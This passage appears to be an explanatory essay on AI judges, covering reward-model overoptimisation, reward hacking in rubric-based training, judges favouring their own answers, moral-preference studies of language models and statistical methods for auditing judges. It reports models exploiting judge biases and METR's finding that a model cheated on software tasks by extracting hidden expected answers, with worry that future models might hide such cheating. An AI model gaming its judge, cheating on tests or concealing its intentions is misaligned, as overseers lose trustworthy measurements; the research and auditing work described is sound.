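The numbers α and β depend on the judge and the method. Roughly, α is the benefit of following the judge and β is the harm from following it too far. Under best-of-n selection, the true score peaks at a distance of d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value about 2.7 times further out. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, taking the best of 148 answers would raise the true score by 1 point, but taking the best of 60,000 would raise it by 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using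 data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because heavily optimised answers are unlike the ones the judge learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, the judge may keep rewarding extra length well beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the judge's scores cannot explain the decline. Some answers score well by luck, so the true score rises less than the judge's score, but under fairly ordinary assumptions the true score still rises.

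Larger judges had a smaller β, and judges trained on more comparisons also held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. However, the 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate a judge. Their "true" score also came from a model, so the results don't measure any difference between that model's preferences and what people want.

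### Current judges and written criteria

Many developers now use a language model to score answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical and science questions. The weaker of their two judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

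At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly met criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training, most of the new credit the weaker judge gave was for criteria that the panel thought the answers did not meet. On a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weaker judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

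The stronger judge did not fix faults in the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. A similar rubric for the housing law would reward a plan for mentioning tenants, owners and commuters, and would hardly penalise it for being wrong about them.

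Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim to have proved that this imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each set-up only once, and the panel could share some of the judges' faults.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with a newer model. On medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. A consistently harsher judge could explain the gap between the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge might have become less accurate as the answers changed.

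To be surer of the cause, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased the scoring by giving answers a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On the medical test, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise instead lowered it to 36.1.

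Models exploited a bias sooner when good answers already tended to have the favoured feature. This could make early exploitation hard to notice, because the feature and real quality would increase together. Judges in ordinary use also have biases that nobody planted, including towards long answers, flattery and statements that the answer is correct.

A judge's marks can also stop separating better answers from worse ones, which leaves the model nothing to learn from them. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a training run in which, by step 600, all eight answers to the same prompt received full marks for 41.2% of prompts.

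### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may overrate answers that it or a related model wrote. This matters most when the model under training is also the judge, as it was for some tasks in DeepSeek-V4, because training could then strengthen the model's existing faults. But a judge's high score for its own answers doesn't prove bias, since those answers may be better.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate the two. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had people rate them, and then had the same nine models judge them. In simplified form, they fitted the equation

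judge's score = a + b × human rating + c (if the answer is its own) + f (if it comes from a related model).

Suppose a judge scores each answer at 0.8 times the rating people give it, and adds 0.25 if the answer is its own. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to one from an unrelated model. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

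Human ratings are expensive, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with scores from independent AI judges rather than from people. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) also uses outside judges, and checks 283 of their decisions by hand. Without human checks, a mistake that all the judges share could pass for real quality.

Apparent self-preference may also come from uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong may not recognise the right answer either, so it may pick its own answer partly by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. On reading questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across the experiments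 they repeated, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier findings were still statistically significant after correcting for it.

Self-preference seems to be real in some judges but much smaller than early studies suggested. The reason for a judge's mistake matters little in training, though, because the system learns to repeat whatever the judge rewards.

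### A measurement that depended on how cheating was scored

The research organisation METR (2026) ran into a related problem in June when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated tasks on which the model had cheated.

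| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. If the scorer had accepted every apparent success, the model's measured time horizon would have been more than 20 times as long as it was under METR's usual rule.

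METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to complete the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left several of the longest, most informative tasks without any data. METR concluded from the longer trend and from other test results, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of others.

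METR did not establish that training had caused the cheating, and says the wording of the instructions can also affect how often it happens. The usual rule works only if somebody detects the cheating. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, and would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. It credits OpenAI with not training on the model's written reasoning, since doing so could teach the model to conceal its intentions.

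OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Testing the changes a judge brings about

In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue that once a hospital uses an AI judge's scores to choose or train a system, the judge becomes part of what the hospital is testing. They argue that its scores should therefore not be the only evidence that the change was an improvement.

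Suppose an AI system writes notes on doctors' appointments, and one note omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's rubric doesn't mention follow-up advice, the note may pass. If the hospital then keeps whichever prompt gets the highest scores, such omissions could become more common even as the scores improve. Adding follow-up advice to the rubric might not be enough, because in one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, judges of eight designs did little better than chance at noticing missing facts.

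They accept agreement with clinicians as evidence about what a judge's scores mean. If the scores also change the system, they want a separate test:

- The hospital compares the new version with the one it would replace, using sealed cases that played no part in development.
- The assessors had no part in building the judge or choosing the new version, and they do not know which version produced each answer or how the judge scored it.
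- The hospital decides in advance what result would justify the change, and assesses harms separately.

The same rules apply when a team tries a few prompts and keeps the one that scores best, even if the team doesn't think of this as training. Sealed cases stop being independent once a team uses their results to revise its system. Broad changes that would be hard to reverse need a trial in real use.

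A second AI judge can't replace this test. In another study they cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from a different family. Counting the correct diagnoses revealed a harm that the second judge had not: the prompt also reduced them by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

The cited studies on training with medical rubrics did not measure harm to patients, so the argument rests on a plausible risk. I think the argument is still strong, because the worse a judge's blind spots are, the less its own scores will reveal them.

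For the housing law, officials could try the chosen plan in randomly selected districts and have people who had not seen the judge's scores measure rents, though this would test only the plan's short-run effects.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to keep a second judge out of training and stop training when its scores begin to fall. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, that would have meant stopping around step 240. Their stronger judge cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge, so they used it only every 20 steps. A held-out judge is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the training judge. If it is used to decide when to stop, the final system has been selected using its scores, so those scores are no longer a separate test.

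Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weaker judge's score was still rising near the end of the run. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent search the training records for signs that a model was exploiting its judge. In six runs with known exploitation, the agent's estimate of when the exploitation began was off by an average of 20 steps. Because all six runs involved exploitation, they don't measure how often the agent would raise false alarms.

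Developers can also refresh the judge by training it on the system's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that if k fresh judges each cover an equal part of the distance d, reinforcement learning gains an extra

β · d · log k

in true score. It follows from their formula that four judges would allow the system to go four times as far before the true score peaked, and the peak would be four times as high. But this assumes that each new judge is as good at assessing the latest answers as the first was at assessing the early ones, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the steps become too small. Refreshing also requires somebody to label the new answers correctly, which becomes harder as systems learn to mislead people.

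Yang and colleagues changed the rubric instead of the judge, ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step so that the same trick would not earn a reward every time. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was about 57 with this change, compared with 50.4 without it, but the score still fell at least 16 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faults in the rubrics before training starts.

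Developers can also limit how hard they optimise, often by penalising a system for moving too far from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty helped about as much as stopping training early.

Officials choosing among the 1,000 housing plans could similarly pick at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Their chance of picking a harmful plan would then be 5% instead of 83%, though they would probably miss the best one. They would not need to know which plans were harmful, but they would need some idea of how many were. If 50 of the top 100 were harmful, they would still pick a harmful one half the time.

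## Is there a standard for verdicts about value, and do AI judges meet it?

People can check an AI judge's figure for rents against a rent register, but philosophers disagree about what standard, if any, exists for checking the judge's verdict that the country was better off.

### What would make a verdict correct

The three main accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same housing law. In the earlier example, the law does more good than harm only if a dollar to a tenant counts for more than about $1.67 to an owner.

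Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If a tenant's dollar really counts double, the law left the country better off, even if every citizen would deny it after a lifetime of thought. Sparks supports this view in *Machines and Moral Judgment* by distinguishing whether something satisfies a preference from whether it is good. He points out that majorities have preferred to keep people in subservient roles because of their race or gender. He thinks evil preferences should count for nothing, even if everyone shares them.

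No instrument detects goodness, so realists need indirect evidence. Sparks notes that whatever is right is right because of its other features, such as relieving suffering. It seems to follow that two laws alike in every other respect are equally good, so a judge that approves one and rejects the other has made at least one mistake. But a judge could pass this test and still be wrong, for example if it always counted owners' dollars double. Beyond this test, people can only compare the judge's verdicts with their own firmest moral beliefs. Prewitt thinks that questions of value may well have true answers, but that any attempt to measure them also picks up information about whoever is measuring.

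On the reflection account, a verdict is correct if people would endorse it after thinking clearly and for long enough, with all the facts. Carlsmith's idea of human-like philosophy is close to this. If more thought would raise the weight people give a tenant's dollar from 1.5 to 2, the correct verdict is that the law was good.

This makes a judge partly testable. Officials could have it predict what 200 citizens will think of the law after studying it for a year, seal the prediction, and later compare it with what the citizens actually think. If the judge predicted that 70% would approve and only 45% did, it was wrong about what they would think after a year's reflection. It might still be right about what they would think after ideal reflection, which nobody can observe. People would also have to decide what makes reflection ideal. Tenants and owners might end the year disagreeing more than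 when they began.

On the pluralist account, several standards are reasonable and none is uniquely right. Suppose a reasonable person could count a dollar to a tenant as worth anywhere from 1 to 3 dollars to an owner. The correct verdict would be that the law was good by some reasonable standards and bad by others, and a judge that answered only "better off" would be overconfident. If the reasonable range ran from 2 to 3, "better off" would be correct. To show that a judge was wrong, people would have to show that no reasonable standard supported its verdict, or that it had hidden a real disagreement. They would first need to agree on which standards are reasonable, which is itself a question of value.

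Sparks also mentions philosophers who think moral judgements are desires, with no objective standard of correctness. If they are right, a judge could still be mistaken about rents or what tenants want, but its final verdict on the law would be neither correct nor incorrect.

### Which states of the world models prefer

To judge how good the world is, a model has to rank states of the world. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this coherently. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and presented them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to say which implied state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B".

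The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the two descriptions. They took the share of answers that favoured a description as the probability that the model preferred it. Since 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, concentrating on descriptions that seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons.

They then gave each description x a utility, a number for how much the model values it. The utility varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency in the answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

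P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x is one point better on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the answers. If no set of utilities matches them well, the model has no coherent ranking.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options, but the largest models' preferences did so in less than 1%. Utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

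However, a model's preferences can be coherent and still be wrong. Reversing all of them, so that the model preferred more poverty to less, would add no cycles to the ranking, and utilities would fit the reversed preferences just as well.

### Ten lives for one

Mazeika and colleagues also worked out how models trade one good against another. They asked about different quantities N of each good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

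U(N) = a · ln N + b,

where a and b depend on the good. Two quantities are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers say the same model may deny preferring one country's people if someone asks it directly.

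Realists who think that lives count equally would call these trades mistaken. It is also hard to imagine that many people would endorse them after reflection, or that a reasonable standard would support them. A test like this can therefore identify a bad judge without settling which account of correctness is true.

The exact rates are less certain than the rankings. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. When a is 0.5, a gap of 1.15 in b produces a rate of ten to one, and an error of 0.35 in that gap would double or halve the rate. The researchers dropped goods for which the curve fitted badly, but a modest error in the remaining fits can still change the rates a lot. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rates may not apply to the models of late 2026.

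The answers might also depend on how the researchers asked. They tested this with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, using seven languages, different punctuation, deliberate typing errors, rephrased questions and different labels for the options. They also placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The utilities stayed highly correlated across all these changes.

That is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but weaker evidence about close comparisons. The 500 descriptions include an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and a model could rank the asteroid near the bottom in every language while reversing the order of two countries from one language to another. All of these variations also required the model to choose, so it had no direct way to rate two lives as equal.

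When models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever description came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then predict the models' other choices better. Averaging would not remove a habit of breaking ties by content, such as always choosing the poorer country. That habit could produce small gaps between countries, but it would not explain why a model gave up ten lives to save one.

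A model's verdict on 2060 depends partly on how it values the future. When GPT-4o was given a choice between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later, its answers came close to hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a benefit t years away by 1 + kt for some fixed k. This can reverse a ranking merely because time has passed. Suppose k is 0.1, and one plan brings a benefit of 100 in ten years while another brings 160 in twenty. Today they are worth 50 and about 53, so the second plan is better. Ten years later they are worth 100 and 80, so the first is better. GPT-4o's choices concerned money, and a model might treat people's welfare differently.

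Asking several models may not correct such faults. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, probably because they learned from much of the same text.

The researchers also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly. They simulated the assembly by giving another model profiles based on American census data, with six simulated citizens voting on each question. After training, a small Llama model's answers matched the majority vote on 90.6% of new questions, up from 73.2%. This shows that developers can change a model's preferences. But the simulated citizens didn't discuss the questions before voting, and their votes were a model's estimate of what Americans prefer now. Real citizens might endorse something very different after a year of study.

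### AI advice and an ethicist's advice

Other researchers have asked people to rate AI systems' moral advice. Several used "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared his advice with GPT-4's. The raters were people recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with experience of ethical decisions. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024), their ratings of how valuable the advice was did not differ significantly between the two sources.

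*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American, which covered the study before peer review, quotes the researchers' claim that such models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". It also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised skepticism about such findings.

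The word "perceived" in the title matters because raters can make moral mistakes too. If most of them undervalue tenants' interests, they will prefer advice that does the same. *Limitations of Computational Morality*, a paper on using AI for moral improvement, raises a more basic doubt, noting that claims about artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible at all.

Style can also affect ratings. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated moral explanations by university students and GPT-4 without knowing who had written each one. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's apparent advantage to its writing style. To reduce this problem, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*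 showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies before asking it for advice on 20 of his dilemmas.

Even when the style matches, raters may pay little attention to the reasons, as the experiment by Landes and colleagues suggests. An average rating can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a model scores 6 out of 7 on 48 dilemmas and 1 on the other two, while an ethicist scores 5.5 on all 50. The model's average is 5.8, so it ranks above the ethicist despite giving terrible advice twice. If a country used the model to judge laws, two such failures might matter more than the 48 good answers.

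On the reflection account, such ratings are some evidence about value, since they show what people endorse after reading two replies. They would be stronger evidence if the raters had weeks to think and heard the best objections to each reply.

In the AI Philosophy Competition, specialists will assess original essays written mainly by AI systems. Entrants can submit up to three essays by 31 October 2026, with a report on how they produced each one. A committee of philosophers that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will announce the results at the end of January 2027. The essays may help show whether AI systems' philosophical skill is lagging behind their other abilities, as Wei Dai fears. A prize would not show that an essay's conclusion was true, just as admiration for Parfit does not show that he was right.

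### Right answers for the right reasons

A judge might give good moral verdicts for bad reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), a *Nature* paper by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. It defines performance as producing morally appropriate answers, and competence as producing them because of morally relevant considerations.

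The difference matters when a case is unlike the ones used to test the judge. Suppose a judge approves housing laws whenever the report sounds compassionate. If past reports mostly used compassionate language about good laws, the judge will perform very well on them. It will fail when someone describes a harmful law in compassionate language. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham gives the example of a model deciding who receives organ transplants. It quotes the researchers' view that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale.

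Most existing tests cannot make this distinction. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that these tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. An evaluation simulator could do very well on them. Reading a model's explanations may not help either, because the model could learn which considerations graders like to see mentioned.

Researchers would learn more by changing one detail at a time. In the transplant case, they could change a patient's surname, and then the patient's chance of surviving the operation. A competent model would respond only to the second change. For the housing law, they could change the number of families evicted without altering the tone of the report. This resembles the test that Chen and colleagues applied to scientific claims, except that researchers would have to decide which details are morally relevant. Few people would dispute that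 the surname is irrelevant, but many would disagree about whether to favour a younger patient over an older one.

Tests of moral competence also differ in what they measure. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which does not explicitly require acting for the right reasons. MINT Lab observes in *Language Model Moral Competence* that tests reach different conclusions about the same abilities because they define competence differently. A high score is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the test used. Many tests also adapt psychological questionnaires written for people.

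### When more than one rating is defensible

If pluralists are right, some questions of value have more than one acceptable answer. Researchers usually ignore this when choosing a judge: they have several people rate each item, treat the most common rating as correct, and pick the judge that matches it most often. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show that this method can pick the wrong judge when a person could reasonably give an item more than one rating, which they call rating indeterminacy.

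Suppose a panel considers four past housing laws. Its members first choose between "better off" and "worse off", then list every verdict they would accept as reasonable.

| Law | Most common choice | Verdicts the panel accepts | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better | Better or worse | Better | Worse |
| 2 | Better | Better or worse | Better | Worse |
| 3 | Worse | Better or worse | Worse | Better |
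| 4 | Worse | Worse only | Better | Worse |

Judge A matches the most common choice on three laws and Judge B on one, so the usual method picks Judge A. But Judge A's verdict on the fourth law is the only one in the table that the panel considers unreasonable.

Forcing raters to choose one rating can make them seem to disagree when they hold the same view. Two raters may both think "better" and "worse" are defensible, yet break the tie differently. Models may also break ties differently from people. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot, in general, use the single rating each person chose to work out which ratings people would accept, even if nobody makes careless mistakes.

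The proposed remedy is to ask each person for every rating they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen this way.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows how much can depend on the missing information. It used online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Raters could choose only one option, so nobody knew how many of those who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. The researchers tried several assumptions about that number, counted a comment as toxic if at least half the raters would accept the label, and calculated how often each judge made the same decision.

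| Assumed chance that someone who did not choose "toxic" would accept it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Scoring the models by whether they matched the most common rating favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every row, because the assumption did not change people's ratings. But Mistral Small was the better judge in the last two rows. The researchers could not tell which row was true, so the figures do not show which model was better.

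They recommend avoiding the problem by adding a "maybe" option to the questions and telling people to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. A forced choice would hide that judgment. In simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. Officials testing an AI judge of housing laws could likewise let their panel answer "reasonable people could say either".

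The panel might still accept the wrong verdicts. In a society where nearly everyone approved of racial discrimination, a panel would accept a law that evicted families because of their race, and an AI judge that condemned it would score badly. Asking panelists for every rating they consider reasonable reveals more about what they think, but people still need another reason to trust the panel.

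## How to test a judge without an answer key

Officials have no answer key for the state of the country in 2060. They can still test a judge by having experts check some of its verdicts, giving it invented cases, looking for contradictions, comparing it with other judges, and recording its verdicts now to score later. Each method catches only some mistakes.

### Checking a random sample

In an audit, officials pick verdicts at random and experts carefully work out the right answer to each. If the judge's true error rate is e, the chance that n checks find no mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 300 checks and no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

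1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

If a judge makes no mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives an approximate upper limit on its error rate. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without a mistake, and a single mistake in 300 checks would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Usami and colleagues found that two judges never preferred one of two identical answers in 102 tasks, but they could conclude only that each judge did so less than 2.9% of the time.

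The limit applies only to the kind of question in the sample. If 290 of the 300 verdicts are about rents and 10 are about commuting times, the error rate on commuting times could still be as high as 26%. The sample cannot include verdicts on what rents would have been without the law, because the experts could not establish the right answers.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose the 300 verdicts cover 15 cities, with 20 from each, and errors within a city have a correlation of 0.1 because they rely on the same records. The audit is then worth roughly

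300 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 103

independent checks, and the limit rises to about 3%. Mistakes can cluster by question too. The judge in Zhu's marking experiment made 85 mistakes on 130 checklist items, and five of those items accounted for 25 of them. Listing mistakes by item, as well as giving the overall rate, would show officials which instructions to rewrite.

Officials who use a judge to pick the best of many plans need a different sample, because the judge's mistakes can be concentrated among the highest-scoring plans. The experts should check the plans that officials might adopt.

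### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

A judge that is too generous can still be useful if officials know by how much. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine verdicts with a few expert labels. Let f be the judge's verdict and Y the expert's, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones, the estimated share that should pass is

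θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ).

The first term is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled cases, and the second is how much it overrates the labelled ones.

Suppose a judge reads the files on 10,000 new apartments and decides whether each meets a published standard for size, safety and cost. It passes 80% of them. Experts visit another 400, chosen at random, and find that the judge's pass rate for those apartments is 6 percentage points too high. Subtracting that error gives a corrected estimate that 74% of the 10,000 meet the standard.

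The margin of error depends on how the judge's mistakes are spread. If it wrongly passed 32 of the 400 apartments and wrongly failed 8, the variance of its errors is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of its verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The 95% margin is then

1.96 × √(0.0964/400 + 0.16/10,000) ≈ 3.1 percentage points,

so the true share is probably between 71% and 77%. Without the judge, the 400 visits would give a margin of 4.3 points, and the experts would need about 750 visits to do as well. Having the judge read a million files would reduce the margin only to 3.0 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of visits.

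The method works for any judge, however it reaches its verdicts, and *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirms that the method's confidence intervals are valid. But a poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge had wrongly passed 80 of the 400 apartments and wrongly failed 56, the correction would still be 6 points, but the margin would be 5.7 points, and officials would do better to ignore the judge.

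Chen, Lu and colleagues analyse a version of prediction-powered inference that gives less weight to an uninformative judge in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). They also prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than an older method, which estimates how often the judge passes good cases and how often it passes bad ones, then uses those rates to estimate the true share of good cases. In the first apartment example, the older method would also give 74%, but with a margin of 4.2 points.

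All these calculations require the labelled cases to be a random sample of the cases officials want to know about. For example, officials could not use visits to apartments in the capital to correct verdicts on apartments in small towns.

A correction can also become outdated when someone edits the judge's instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes judges whose prompts contained example verdicts. When most of the examples were "yes", the measured accuracy of the same set of answers rose by 26.8 points on one test. A similar majority of "no" examples left the judge close to the human consensus. Officials would need new expert labels after such an edit.

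The correction applies to the average but does not show which verdicts are wrong. In the first example, the judge would be wrong about roughly 1,000 of the 10,000 apartments, and a family would not know whether theirs was one of them. The 74% also includes any mistakes the experts made. If they all missed the same fire hazard, visiting more apartments would not correct the estimate.

Expert labels are expensive, so *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to choose which cases to label when estimating how closely a judge agrees with people. The method draws 20 random subsets of the cases and measures how closely the judge agrees with other AI models on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its level across all the cases. On 15 datasets, this reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with labelling a random subset, or gave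 the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels.

The saving depends on the other models resembling people in the relevant way. The chosen subset is also not a simple random sample, so the guarantees of prediction-powered inference do not apply to it. Officials could use this method to reject unpromising judges with little effort, then test the remaining ones on a random sample.

### Planting cases with known answers

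Officials can also invent cases whose answers they know, which is especially useful for counterfactual questions. For example, researchers could simulate a country with and without the housing law, using the same migration and interest rates in both runs. Suppose the median rent ends at $1,500 with the law and $1,650 without it. The judge sees only the records from the first run and has to estimate the law's effect on rent, which the researchers know is a reduction of $150.

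Planted cases can vary in difficulty. Usami and colleagues wrote answers that met different numbers of a task's five requirements, so they knew which of two answers was better and by how much. Llama 3.1 8B picked the better answer 61% of the time when that answer met one more requirement than the other, and 100% of the time when it met five more. A similar test for housing could gradually shrink the law's effect until the judge no longer detected it.

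Making a judge more cautious can hide real differences. With ordinary instructions, Qwen 2.5 32B picked a winner 25.8% of the time when two differently worded answers were equally good. Stricter instructions reduced this to zero, but when the answers differed by one requirement, the model detected the difference only 50% of the time, down from 94%. Officials therefore need to plant both cases where the law made no difference and cases where it did.

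People testing a judge should also report results for each kind of planted case separately. Llama 3.1 8B never preferred one of two identical passages of text, but it always stated a preference between two blank answers. Combining the results gave a failure rate of 67%, which wrongly suggested a problem with ordinary text.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses planted changes to test for 12 kinds of bias and reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, remained highly susceptible to several of them. Planted cases can also be too easy to reveal a judge's mistakes. On an early version of Zhu's test, judges' marks matched the correct ones almost perfectly, which left almost no mistakes to study. Zhu made the test harder by replacing many of the missing points with decoy sentences that made a different claim on the same subject.

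Planting mistakes can help engineers estimate how many real ones a judge has missed. Suppose they hide 50 mistakes in the million-line housing simulation, and the judge finds 45 of them, or 90%, along with 18 that nobody planted. If real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the simulation contained about 18 / 0.9 = 20 real mistakes, and the judge missed about two. But engineers can plant only the kinds of mistake they can think of, and the real ones that remain may be harder to find. A capable judge might also recognise a planted case as a test and examine it more carefully than usual.

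### Looking for contradictions

People can sometimes tell that two answers cannot both be right without knowing which one is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such contradictions to test AI systems that are more capable than people. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) recommends such checks for AI evaluators in general.

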